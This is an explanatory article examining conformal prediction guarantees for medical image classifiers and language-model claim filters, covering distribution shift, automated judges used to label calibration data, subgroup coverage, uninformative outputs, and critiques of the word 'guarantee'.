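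At a nominal 90%, coverage was between about 83% and 91% for machine translation and between 94% and 97% for general English text. When Ulmer and colleagues added random noise to the models' internal representations to imitate a shift, coverage stayed close to the target because the sets grew. But nobody can compute the penalty in practice, so a user can't tell in advance what the guarantee amounts to. The weights also depend on the data in a way that the original proof does not allow. Ulmer and colleagues warn that conformal prediction could create "a false sense of security" and advise checking coverage separately for sensitive inputs. (Even perfect coverage in this sense would mean only that the set contained the next token of some reference text, which may or may not be true.)

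A penalty for distribution shift can also make a result sound better than it is. *C-GRPO* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model, trained and calibrated on school mathematics problems at a nominal level of 88%, on other subjects, including graduate-level science. Coverage was consistently above "the theoretical lower bound", but this bound already allows for the shift. If a bound subtracts the distance between two datasets from the nominal level, and the distance is 0.3, the guarantee falls from 88% to 58%. Coverage of 70% would satisfy that bound, so a reader who sees that the bound held may not realise that coverage could still be below the 88% the user asked for.

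### Would larger models do better?

The models in these shift tests are small by current standards. The largest, tested by Kotte, has 72 billion parameters, and most of the others have fewer than 10 billion. Chen and colleagues include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only to compare answer quality before filtering. The measured losses of coverage are therefore poor estimates of how much coverage a frontier model would lose.

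A more capable model does not make calibration cases and new cases exchangeable, so the proof of coverage still does not apply. But the model may lose less coverage in practice. In Kotte's experiments, the average error on news articles fell from 42% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 24% for the 72-billion-parameter model, which makes more targets achievable.

Conformal factuality also has a minimum coverage that depends on the model. Deleting claims can't make a wholly correct answer wrong, as long as the program that merges the remaining claims adds no errors. If 95% of a model's unfiltered answers to new questions are free of false claims, then at least 95% of its filtered answers will be too, however badly the threshold fits. That model would meet a 90% coverage target under shift with or without the filter.

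Prediction sets have no such floor. A threshold that is too strict can exclude the model's first choice even when that choice is right. This happened with many of the blood-cell images, whose sets were empty.

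## Who decides that an answer was correct?

A conformal guarantee can mislead even if nothing changes after calibration, because it depends on the labels in the calibration set. Each label is a person's or program's verdict on whether an answer or claim is correct, and the method treats that verdict as the truth. The theorem therefore limits how often new outputs would fail the same check, which may differ from how often they are false.

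A hospital can reuse its X-ray labels with a new classifier, but a new language model writes new text that needs new labels. This is expensive, and most researchers leave the job to software. (The word "judge" below covers both people and programs.)

Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge in a footnote that their guarantee holds for any definition of factual support, including the verdicts of domain experts, crowd workers or "even an automated fact checker". The proof only requires that the judge accept an empty answer, so a judge that accepted everything would qualify. Calibration would then require no deletions, and the guarantee would hold at any level with every false claim still in the text.

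### Five papers and their judges

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends conformal factuality by learning better confidence scores for claims and by lowering the stated probability of correctness for difficult prompts so that more of the answer is kept. The table compares its judges with those in four papers discussed earlier.

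| Paper and task | An output counts as correct if | Calibration outputs labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Quach and colleagues, radiology reports | A program assigns it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report | 0 |
| Quach and colleagues, single sentences from those reports | It has a word-overlap score of at least 0.4 with a sentence by the radiologist | 0 |
| Quach and colleagues, news summaries | It has a word-overlap score of at least 0.35 with a human summary | 0 |
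| Quach and colleagues, trivia | It matches a reference answer exactly, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation | 0 |
| Mohri and Hashimoto, biographies, search queries and mathematics | The researchers themselves accept every remaining claim | 50 per task, half of them for calibration in the main test |
| Cherian and colleagues, medical questions | GPT-3.5-Turbo finds every remaining claim supported by a reference answer | 0 |
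| Cherian and colleagues, biographies | A language model finds at most three remaining claims unsupported by Wikipedia | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues (ConU), general and medical questions | A similarity model scores it above 0.7 against a reference answer | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues, biographies, search queries and mathematics | gpt-5-nano accepts every remaining claim | 0, plus 200 claims to check the judge |

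People still contribute to the automatic methods, mostly by writing the reference answers. Quach and colleagues also chose their word-overlap thresholds after looking at examples. But only Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their own calibration outputs by hand.

The word-overlap score in the table, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. "There is a pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion" share four of their five words, so they score 0.8, twice what a sentence from a radiology report needs to pass. "Mild cardiomegaly" and "The heart is mildly enlarged" mean the same thing but score zero. Quach and colleagues accurately describe sentences that pass as ones that "almost match" the reference. But the filter built on this rule is supposed to tell a radiologist which sentences are correct,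 and for that purpose a sentence that almost matches can be worse than one that doesn't match at all, because it may say the opposite of the reference.

Whole radiology reports are checked with CheXbert, a program that labels each of 14 conditions as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. A small effusion on the left and a large one on the right would probably both count as "present", so a report could get the side and the size wrong and still pass. The check can also be too strict. A report that says there is no fracture does not match one that doesn't mention fractures, even though the two do not contradict each other.

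In ConU, Wang and colleagues measure similarity of meaning instead of shared words. This handles paraphrases better, but related medical terms can be similar without being interchangeable. Hyperkalaemia (too much potassium in the blood) and hypokalaemia (too little) occur in similar contexts, and a similarity model might well score them above the 0.7 threshold. The coverage Wang and colleagues report is the share of questions for which the set contained an answer that met this threshold.

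Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer the medical questions and then judge each claim in its answers against a reference answer. Physicians wrote the reference answers for 201 questions, but a language model wrote many of the others. GPT-3.5-Turbo also helped produce the confidence scores by answering each question several times and checking which claims recurred. If it has learned something false about a drug, it may repeat the error in most of its answers, which raises the claim's score. Comparing the claim with the reference answer should then reveal the error, but where the reference is vague, the model may make the same error when it judges the claim.

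A judge that relies on a reference can also reject true claims. If an answer includes the correct claim that people receive the shingles vaccine in two doses, but the reference mentions only the recommended age, the judge marks the claim as unsupported. At a nominal level of 90%, the filter kept an average of 24% of the claims in the medical answers, or 39% with the improved scores. Cherian and colleagues blame the confidence scores, which are only weakly related to the truth. Some claims may instead have been deleted because the judge was too strict during calibration.

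### Choices that no judge can avoid

Even a careful human judge has to decide what "correct" means. Mohri and Hashimoto counted factual and subjective claims as correct, and unverifiable and false claims as incorrect. The statement that a politician was widely admired could therefore pass as subjective, while a true but obscure detail about his childhood could fail as unverifiable. Both choices are defensible, but other researchers could choose differently and get a different threshold from the same answers.

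The stated probability can depend heavily on the standard for correctness. Cherian and colleagues count a biography as a success if it has no more than three false claims. They chose this looser standard because, if they allowed no false claims and still kept most of the text, the stated probability would rarely exceed 50%. They are explicit about this choice and suggest that some errors are tolerable in tasks such as recommending holiday activities. A reader who sees only the probability can't tell which standard it refers to.

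In conformal factuality, the judge also labels separate claims and never reads the finished text. This saves a lot of work because one round of labels covers every possible threshold. But Mohri and Hashimoto have to assume the program that merges the claims neither adds nor removes any. They suggest showing the list of claims next to the merged text so that users can check this.

### From the judge's verdict to the truth

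Suppose the theorem holds and the judge would reject at most a share α of new outputs. Let β be the share of all outputs that the judge accepts although they are wrong. Every wrong output is either rejected or accepted, so

P(wrong) = P(wrong and rejected) + P(wrong and accepted) ≤ P(rejected) + P(wrong and accepted) ≤ α + β.

When a method returns a set of answers, the output is "wrong" if the set contains no correct answer. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.08, up to 18% of outputs may be wrong, so the developer can claim only that at least 82% are correct, instead of 90%.

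The true error rate reaches 18% only if every rejected output is wrong. In general, some will be correct. Let γ be the share of all outputs that are correct but rejected. If the judge rejects exactly 10% of outputs, the true error rate is 10% + β − γ. With β = 8% and γ = 3%, it is 15%. With β = 0 and γ = 6%, it is 4%. The guarantee then holds, but the method removes more text or returns larger sets than the guarantee requires.

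Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee also holds for the true standard if the judge used in calibration never accepts an output that the true standard would reject. Their example is word-for-word matching, which suits trivia answers because an exact match with the reference is rarely wrong. Most errors there will be rejections of correct answers in an unexpected form. The proof doesn't cover their word-overlap rule for sentences, because that rule can accept a sentence that means the opposite of the reference, as the pleural effusion example shows.

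A β of 8% means that 8% of all outputs are wrong but accepted by the judge. If 18% of all outputs are wrong, the judge misses 44% of the wrong ones. Such a judge need not be unusually bad at checking single claims, because one false claim makes a whole answer wrong, and small errors on claims can add up to large errors on answers. Suppose each filtered answer has ten claims, and each claim that the judge accepts has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. About 18% of the accepted answers then contain a false claim. If the judge accepts 90% of answers, only about 74% of all answers are both accepted and free of false claims.

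More calibration data does not reduce β, and random-split evaluation can't reveal it.

### How often does a model judge disagree with people?

Chen and colleagues measured how often gpt-5-nano agrees with human annotators. They drew 200 claims at random from their biography data and had two graduate students label each one independently. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an individual human annotator.

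The figures support this conclusion, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. With 200 claims, each agreement rate has a standard error of about three points, so the model's small lead over the students could easily be due to chance. And if two educated people disagree on 27% of claims, matching one of them is a modest achievement.

One can also use the three rates to work out how often each judge disagreed with both of the others, because with yes-or-no labels, any split among three judges leaves exactly one alone. The model was alone on about 20 claims, one student on about 28 and the other on about 27. (The exact counts each include half a claim, so one of the published rates must be slightly off, or a label is missing.) The students agreed with each other on 146 claims, and the model disagreed with them on about 13% of these.

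The bound depends on the direction of these errors, which agreement rates do not show. If the model accepted all 20 claims against the students' verdict, about 10% of all claims would be wrong but accepted, whereas if it rejected all 20, none would be. The second possibility is probably closer to the truth, because Chen and colleagues instructed the model to accept a claim only if the reference text supported it well, and to reject it if the matter was unclear. Still, just four wrongly accepted claims in a sample of 200 would make a false-accept rate of 2%, which was enough to cause the large gap in the example above.

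All 200 claims in the check came from biographies, so it does not measure the model's errors on medical claims or on steps in a mathematical proof. The check also does not target the claims that survive filtering. A filter keeps the claims that look most credible, so the false claims it keeps are likely to be plausible, and a judge may accept them more often than ordinary false claims.

Human labels can also be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers, so they labelled the outputs themselves and used Google to check claims. They finished labelling before they ran their experiments, so the results could not influence the labels. For medical answers, physicians could similarly label the outputs without seeing the model's confidence scores. A newer model would probably also be a better judge than GPT-3.5-Turbo or gpt-5-nano, but researchers would have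 to test this on the outputs being judged, since newer models may make subtler mistakes too.

### Correcting the estimate with a human-checked sample

A developer can still use a cheap language model as the judge and estimate its errors on a smaller sample that people have checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

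Let θ be the true share of correct outputs. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and q₀ its specificity, the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

of all outputs, and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

as long as q₀ + q₁ is greater than 1, which means that the judge is better than chance.

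Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a system's outputs and, in the human-checked sample, accepts 98% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones. The true share of correct outputs is (0.90 − 0.40)/(0.98 − 0.40), or about 86%. Since β is 5.5%, the α + β bound would support a claim of at least 84.5%. The formula gives a slightly higher figure because it also counts the correct outputs that the judge rejected.

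The correction can also raise the estimate. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. The share of outputs it accepts is higher than true accuracy when true accuracy is below 75%, and lower when it is above. If this judge accepted 90% of a conformal system's outputs, the formula would put true accuracy at 100%, because the judge would accept the same share from a perfect system. At high nominal levels most outputs are correct, so wrongful rejections can outnumber wrongful acceptances even when the judge rejects few of the correct outputs and accepts many of the incorrect ones.

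Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval for θ that accounts for the sampling error in q₀ and q₁. In the 86% example, if people had checked 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs and the judge had labelled a very large number, the 95% interval would run from about 82% to 93%. That interval includes 90%, so 200 checked outputs would not be enough to show that the original claim was too strong. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind, then checking more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

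If people checked 200 random outputs and ignored the judge, they would estimate θ to within about five points either way, which is no worse than the estimate that uses the judge here. Lee and colleagues recognise that the judge may not always help, and work out when their estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone. The advantage is greatest when the judge is accurate, or when a developer can reuse one checked sample for several evaluations.

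A developer who only wants to know whether β is small can simply have people check a random sample of outputs that the judge accepted. If they find no errors in 200 outputs, β is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, and a 90% guarantee supports a claim of 88.5%. If β turns out to be 8%, the developer could calibrate for 98% acceptance by the judge. That would support a claim of 90% if β did not rise, so the developer would have to measure β again at the new threshold. The filter would also delete more text.

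### What the correction assumes about shift

Suppose 86% of outputs were correct in the period the checked sample comes from, but only 70% are correct later because users ask harder questions. The judge from the example would then accept 80.6% of outputs. The formula converts this back to 70%, because it depends on the judge's two error rates and not on the share of correct outputs in the checked sample.

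A simpler correction subtracts the average difference between human and machine verdicts in the checked sample, here 3.8 points, from the judge's new score. That gives 76.8%, which is nearly seven points too high. Prediction-powered inference, a more general method for combining a few human labels with many machine labels, builds on the same idea. Lee and colleagues argue that this method and other existing corrections can become biased under shift, while theirs remains unbiased.

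The claim holds for the kind of shift in this example, where the mix of correct and incorrect outputs changes but the judge's two error rates stay the same. Harder questions may well change those rates too. Suppose the judge rejects only 30% of incorrect answers about drug doses, instead of the 60% measured on general questions, and again accepts 90% of all outputs. True accuracy is then 71%, but the developer would still calculate 86%. Nobody can detect this without new human labels for the drug questions. Hospitals face the same difficulty when they use a threshold from another site.

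Changing the judge has a similar effect. If a provider updates the judge's underlying model, the old error rates may no longer apply, even if the system under test is the same.

### The case for a named judge

Researchers have good reasons to use automatic judges. Cherian and colleagues worked with 8,516 biographies and used a language model to avoid expensive human annotation. Having so many labels allowed them to examine questions that 50 labels could not answer. They found, for example, that ordinary conformal factuality missed its target by different amounts for famous and obscure people, and that their own method corrected this. (By the judge's standard, that is. Wikipedia has less text about obscure people, so the judge may also reject more true claims about them.)

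With 50 human-labelled cases, long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, as seen earlier. With 5,890 machine-labelled cases, the number in one experiment by Cherian and colleagues, the standard deviation falls to about 0.4 points, but β may add an error of unknown size. A developer with a good judge and a small human-checked sample could reasonably prefer the machine-labelled cases. Quach and colleagues describe verdicts from real users as ideal for calibration but often costly to obtain.

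Defenders can also point out that a guarantee relative to a named judge is still true. If the cases are exchangeable, the theorem implies that in at least 90% of cases, on average, gpt-5-nano would label every remaining claim as supported by the reference text. Such a guarantee is also useful because other researchers can run the same judge on the same outputs and check the result, which is much harder when the judges are two graduate students. For some tasks, the judge's criterion is close to what the user wants, as when a trivia answer has to match an official one.

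This defence covers the theorem, but not a claim that doesn't mention the judge. Cherian and colleagues illustrate their method with an answer about the shingles vaccine, filtered once at 90% and once at 63%. They write in the caption that both versions are "guaranteed to include no false claims with the stated probability". Their labels come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. In their limitations section, they discuss users whose questions change over time and confidence scores only weakly related to the truth, but not errors in the labels.

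## Does guaranteed coverage amount to safety?

A hospital's prediction system can be unsafe even if it has none of the problems described so far. Suppose new patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases, every label is right, and 90% of the prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis. Coverage still doesn't depend on which patients the misses affect or how much harm they do, and a system can raise it by giving vaguer answers.

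### Patients behind the average

Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. If the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients, overall coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 62% = 90.5%. The guarantee holds, although the sets miss the right diagnosis nearly five times as often for black patients as for white patients.

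These figures are invented, but Mehrtens and colleagues measured a similar imbalance between diagnoses. They trained networks to distinguish seven skin conditions in HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images, and calibrated them on 500 images. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for common moles and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma. They plot these results without giving numbers. Each curve is an average over five networks with ten calibration draws each, so one unlucky draw can't explain the gap.

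The imbalance is possible because all diagnoses share one threshold. With 500 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is the 451st smallest score, which leaves 49 images above it. If 30 of the 500 images show melanomas, all 30 could be among those 49. A network trained on far more moles than melanomas will probably tend to classify ambiguous lesions as moles, which gives melanomas higher scores.

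The hospital can't guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient without making further assumptions or accepting uninformative sets, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A patient's exact combination of features usually appears nowhere in the calibration data, and a method that assumes nothing about similar patients can't rule out any outcome for her. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates this limit and describes attempts to reach weaker targets.

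One weaker target is 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 5% of patients, however the group is defined. A hospital can meet it by raising overall coverage to 99.5%, because missing more than 10% of patients in such a group would by itself push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. But prediction sets with 99.5% coverage are usually much larger than sets with 90% coverage, and they require at least 199 calibration cases. For numerical outcomes, such as a change in blood pressure, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this crude solution when the groups can be defined in any way.

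A hospital can do better if it names the groups in advance and calibrates each one separately, but finding enough cases is difficult. Seven skin conditions, two sexes and six skin types make 84 combinations. At a 90% target, each combination needs at least nine calibration cases, or 756 in total. With only nine, the threshold is that group's highest score. Mehrtens and colleagues had 500 calibration images for all seven conditions together. They question whether a hospital with that much labelled data should use it for calibration rather than to build a better classifier.

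Separate thresholds can also move the inequality from coverage to set size. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), Lu, Lemay and colleagues tested them on 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, grouped into six skin types from lightest to darkest. They summed the differences in coverage between pairs of skin types into an index of disparity. At the 90% level, separate calibration lowered this index only slightly, from 0.026 to 0.024 with one conformal score and 0.022 with another. The same index for set size rose from about 3.5 to more than 9.

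The prediction sets were largest for the lightest and darkest skin types. Lu and colleagues suggest that this reflects a higher rate of malignancy in patients with light skin and a shortage of images of the darkest skin, which made up about 4% of the dataset. The larger sets may accurately reflect the network's uncertainty, but they give a doctor less help in treating patients with very dark skin, even if coverage for those patients is exactly 90%.

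Cherian and colleagues offer a partial reply for language models. They fit a cut-off that depends on features of the prompt, such as its topic, instead of using one cut-off for every answer. Their method guarantees the stated probability of correctness within each group on a finite list, and the groups may overlap. A developer could list women and patients over 70 as two groups without collecting a separate calibration set for every combination. The guarantee would then hold for each group, but not for women over 70 unless the developer listed them too.

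In the biographies, the method evened out the error rates for famous and obscure people by deleting fewer claims about famous people and more about obscure ones. Texts about obscure people were therefore shorter, much as patients with very dark skin got longer lists. Adding groups can also reduce the number of claims kept. The guarantee is still an average over the members of each group and over calibration draws.

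### Empty texts and crowded sets

Output can be useless despite high coverage, because an empty answer counts as correct and a set of every possible diagnosis always includes the right one. Chen and colleagues point out that aggressive filtering therefore inflates the usual measure of factuality, and they propose four additional measures. The table applies them to an invented batch of 100 answers, of which 40 are empty after filtering and 10 contain a false claim.

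| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality (the usual measure) | Answers with no false claim, including empty ones | 90 of 100 |
| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | 60 of 100 |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty answers with no false claim | 50 of 60 |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information to answer the question | 30 of 100 |
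| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, among questions whose unfiltered answer had enough | 30 of 75 |

The conformal guarantee covers only the first row. A user would find a false claim in one of every six non-empty answers. Of the 75 answers that were good enough before filtering, 45 would no longer be good enough afterward.

Chen and colleagues found that filters calibrated to high targets often left little of use. On the biographies, every scoring method they compared kept few of the true claims at these targets. Giving the scoring model a reference text to check against kept more true claims and left fewer empty answers. A larger scoring model did not reliably help. A version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters left about as many sufficient answers as one with 32 billion.

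They also report that conditional sufficient correctness always matched or exceeded sufficient correctness. This follows from the definitions, since the two measures have the same numerator and the conditional one's denominator is no larger. The comparison is still useful, because dividing sufficient correctness by conditional sufficient correctness gives the share of questions that the model answered sufficiently before any filtering (75% in the example). If that share is low, a better filter can't help much, since it can only delete text.

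Prediction sets fail in the opposite way, by listing too much. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two systems that sort cases into two classes, both with 90% coverage. The first gives a correct single answer in 80% of cases, a wrong one in 10%, and both classes in the remaining 10%. The second gives both classes in 90% of cases and a wrong single answer in the other 10%. The second system is wrong whenever it gives a single answer, yet it has the same coverage as the first.

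More classes don't necessarily solve this. The HAM10K networks classified lesions into seven conditions, but treatment depends mainly on whether a lesion is benign or malignant. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the conditions into these two categories, most of the prediction sets were uninformative because they included both.

In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) asked whether the additional classes in a prediction set were at least plausible. Using cervical smears from a hospital in rural Kenya, they trained three networks to sort small image tiles into four classes: normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion and artefact. Four experts independently labelled each of the 438 test tiles, so the researchers could compare each tile's prediction set with all its expert labels as well as with the majority label. The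 table gives the results for one network, ResNet-50, at a nominal level of 95%.

| How the set is built | Contains the majority label | Average size | Listed classes that an expert chose | Experts' classes that the set lists | Exact match with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every class above a probability cut-off | 89% | 1.60 | 82% | 68% | 34% |
| Most likely classes until their total probability is high enough | 94% | 2.08 | 73% | 75% | 29% |
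| The same, with a penalty for long sets | 97% | 2.29 | 67% | 78% | 22% |

The method with the best coverage had the fewest exact matches. On average, a third of the classes in its sets were ones none of the four experts had chosen. Hagos and colleagues worry that users who see the correct class in a set will assume the other classes are meaningful too.

Conformal prediction does not guarantee that its sets will match the experts' labels. Calibration used a single label per tile, which gave no information about which other classes experts found plausible. The experts also agreed only modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), and a fifth expert might have chosen some of the classes that the four left out. The low rate of exact matches is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it shows that a class's presence in a set is weak evidence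 that an expert would consider it.

Set size was also an unreliable warning. When Hagos and colleagues gave the three networks images of bone marrow cells, which belong to none of the four classes, only one network produced larger sets.

### How much a system has to decline

A system that must give a single answer can't reduce its errors by listing more possible answers, so it has to decline some cases. Kotte gives a lower limit on the share it must decline. Let μ be the error rate if the system answers everything, α the highest acceptable error rate among the answers it gives, and a the share of cases it declines. Assume μ is greater than α.

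The system answers a share 1 − a of all cases, and at most a fraction α of these answers may be wrong, so they contribute at most α(1 − a) to the total error. The declined cases contribute at most a, which happens if the system would have got every one of them wrong. Together they must account for all of μ:

μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a.

Solving for a gives

a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte's largest model had an average error of 24% when it looked for names in news articles. To keep the error among its answers to a target of 10%, it has to decline at least (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 15.6%, of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, it would decline 156 and answer 844, of which 84 could be wrong. The smallest model, with an error of 42%, has to decline at least 35.6%. On a collection of Google queries, where the average error was about 80%, the minimum is 78%.

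Neither more calibration data nor a better conformal method can lower this limit. The calculation assumes a perfect confidence score, with which the model declines only cases it would have gotten wrong. If half of the declined answers would have been right, the first model has to decline 35% of cases instead of 15.6%. If its score is no better than chance, declining cases doesn't change the error rate among the rest, so the model can meet the target only by declining every case.

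If the 10% error target is a share of all cases rather than of the answers given, the minimum share the model must decline falls to 24% − 10% = 14%. A classifier can avoid declining by giving prediction sets, but if its first choice is wrong in 24% of cases and every set includes that choice, at least 14% of the sets must contain two or more answers to reach 90% coverage.

Whether declining to read a scan makes patients safer depends on what happens to the scan next. A hospital with 1,000 scans a week would need someone to read at least 156 of them, and these would tend to be the difficult ones. If no one is available, those patients wait, and the delay isn't counted in the error rate.

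### A missed cancer and a missed mole

Coverage gives every miss the same weight. Suppose two systems each examine 1,000 lesions, 50 of them melanomas and 950 harmless moles. System A leaves out the correct diagnosis for 10 melanomas and 90 moles, while system B leaves it out for 40 melanomas and 60 moles. Both have 90% coverage, but system B is four times as likely to miss a melanoma.

A rare but serious class can have little effect on average coverage. In the cervical smear data, only 52 of the 1,441 calibration tiles showed high-grade lesions. A system that missed all 52 and covered everything else would have 96.4% coverage on the calibration set. These lesions made up a larger share of the test set, 39 of 438 tiles, so a system that missed them all would have had at most 91% coverage there. Eight of the nine systems set to the 95% level covered more than that, so they can't have missed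 all 39. But Hagos and colleagues don't report coverage for each class, and a system with 94% coverage could still have missed about 26 of the 39.

Conformal risk control can account for severity because it bounds an average loss instead of a miss rate. If a missed melanoma counts as 1 and a missed mole as 0.02, system A's losses add up to 11.8 and system B's to 41.2. With 1,000 calibration lesions and a limit of 0.015 on the average loss, the method allows a total of about 14, so system A would pass and system B would have to use larger sets.

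Somebody has to choose the weights before calibration, and even for the same model, the right weights depend on what a doctor will do with the result. Lu and colleagues interviewed four clinicians, who described how hospitals use a CT scan to rule out bleeding before they treat a suspected stroke with a clot-dissolving drug. If the scan misses a bleed, the drug makes it worse, so a tool for this purpose has to catch nearly every bleed even if it raises more false alarms. In an emergency department, doctors may instead want a tool to pick out patients who are almost certainly healthy, so those patients can go home sooner.

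Hospitals should choose the limit as carefully as the weights, because a total of 14 would also allow a system to miss 14 of the 50 melanomas, or 28%, if it missed no moles. A hospital that wants to guarantee a minimum coverage for melanoma should therefore calibrate that class separately, and can give it a stricter target. For 99% coverage, it needs at least 99 melanomas in its calibration set. With the 52 high-grade tiles in the cervical study, the target could be 98.1% at most, even if the tiles were independent.

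Standard risk control also requires that a weighted loss never increase as the prediction set grows. Missed diagnoses meet this condition because a larger set can only reduce them. But a larger set can cause more harm from false alarms, for example if adding melanoma leads to an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital using the standard method therefore has to leave that harm out of the loss.

Cherian and colleagues extend their group-level guarantees to general losses of this kind. They suggest that a developer could require a higher probability of correctness for high-stakes prompts, but they didn't test this. In their medical experiment, they instead varied the probability with the aim of keeping at least 70% of each answer's claims, and the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%. Requiring a higher probability for dangerous questions would delete more text from the answers to those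 questions.

The proof also assumes that an empty answer has a loss of zero. This is reasonable if only false statements cause harm. But someone who asks a chatbot whether they have taken too much paracetamol, and gets a blank reply, may delay going to hospital. If the developer gave blank replies a loss above zero, deleting the last claim could increase the loss, and the proof would no longer apply.

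## Is the strong wording justified?

People who accept the theorem disagree about whether "guarantee" is the right word. Many developers of conformal methods consider the word accurate because the theorem is true and its conditions are published. Other researchers object to how papers present the theorem to doctors, regulators and users. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further and doubts that such guarantees help much with making decisions.

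### The case for calling it a guarantee

The first defence of the strong wording is that the theorem assumes little. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, who write that a claim of 95% confidence is valid under exchangeability, whatever distribution the data follow. It also quotes Angelopoulos and Bates, who write that "the guarantee always holds" but that the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score. Shafer and Vovk's sentence is accurate as it stands because it includes the condition, while "always" is accurate only for a reader who already knows it.

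Vovk's original version of the method also partly answers the complaint that a clinic calibrates only once. In that version, a hospital adds each patient's score to the calibration set as soon as it learns the correct diagnosis, and recomputes the threshold before the next patient. If there are no ties, each new score's rank among the earlier ones is independent of all previous ranks, so misses at a 90% target behave like independent events, each with a probability of at most 10%. Over a long sequence of patients, at least about 90% of this one hospital's prediction sets will therefore contain the correct diagnosis. But the hospital has to learn every diagnosis promptly, and its patients have to remain exchangeable throughout.

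Defenders also point out that without conformal prediction, users would be left with the model's own probabilities. A neural network may assign 95% probability to diagnoses that are right much less often than that, and users can't tell this from the network itself. The critics agree. Kladny and colleagues start from the premise that medical models tend to give misleading probabilities, and Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) warn in *CLEAR* that modern machine learning "can give a false sense of reliability".

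Still, a hospital can check a model's coverage without conformal prediction. Suppose it shows doctors the model's three most likely diagnoses and finds the right one among them for 450 of 500 held-out patients. An ordinary confidence interval puts long-run coverage between about 87% and 93%, provided that the patients are independent draws from the population the hospital will serve. Most of the assurance comes from the 500 labelled cases and the assumption that future patients resemble them, and conformal prediction needs both too. Conformal prediction adds a way to aim for a chosen coverage level, sets that grow for difficult cases, and a proof that needs only the slightly weaker assumption of exchangeability.

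### Recht's objections

In early 2024, Recht published a series of Substack posts about conformal prediction. Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* summarised and answered his arguments. Hullman studies how people make decisions with data and models, and she is more open to the method than he is.

Recht complains that research on conformal prediction is fixated on guarantees, however useless the resulting intervals may be. His example, as Hullman summarizes it, is that two data points are enough to produce sets with 95% coverage. This is true only because, with so few calibration cases, every set must include every possible answer. The example shows that a guarantee can hold even when the sets are useless, but Recht's complaint is too harsh as a description of the research, because Mohri and Hashimoto reported how much text their filter deleted, and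 Wang and colleagues reported the size of their sets.

He also argues that acting on predictions changes the data they depend on. Suppose 100 intensive care patients get a prediction set that contains only "death", and 80 out of 100 such patients died in the calibration data. Doctors who see the warning treat these patients more aggressively and save 30 of the 80 who would otherwise have died. Only 50 of the 100 sets now contain the actual outcome, so coverage has fallen from 80% to 50% because the warnings helped doctors save patients.

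This objection is strong when doctors can influence the predicted outcome. It is weaker for diagnosis, because a doctor's reaction to a prediction set doesn't change whether the patient already has pneumonia. It is also weaker for filtered answers, because a reader's reaction doesn't change whether the claims are true. In both cases, though, using the system may affect which patients or questions arrive later.

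John Cherian, who co-developed the improved claim filter discussed earlier, replied to Recht about six months later in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?* He found some of Recht's points interesting but thought they needed a longer answer than a social media post. He introduces the method with a university admissions office that wants to admit students who are likely to succeed. Such an office would face another form of Recht's problem, because it learns how admitted students do but not how rejected ones would have done. Its earlier decisions therefore determine who can be in the calibration set.

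Recht's most radical argument is that coverage hardly matters when people can correct their mistakes. If they can, he writes, "point predictions coupled with subsequent action are enough to achieve nearly optimal decisions". A doctor who prescribes the wrong cream for a rash, for example, can see the patient again in two weeks and try another.

Hullman doesn't accept this as a general rule, and several of her readers didn't either. One pointed out that after a wrong diagnosis the remaining options are usually worse than the original ones. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who runs the blog, could see the argument for a series of low-stakes decisions with room to adapt, but not for a single big one. His example was a forecast that a candidate will get 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of three points. Reporting only that the candidate will lose would be terrible, he wrote. (On a bell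 curve, the candidate would still have about a 37% chance of winning.)

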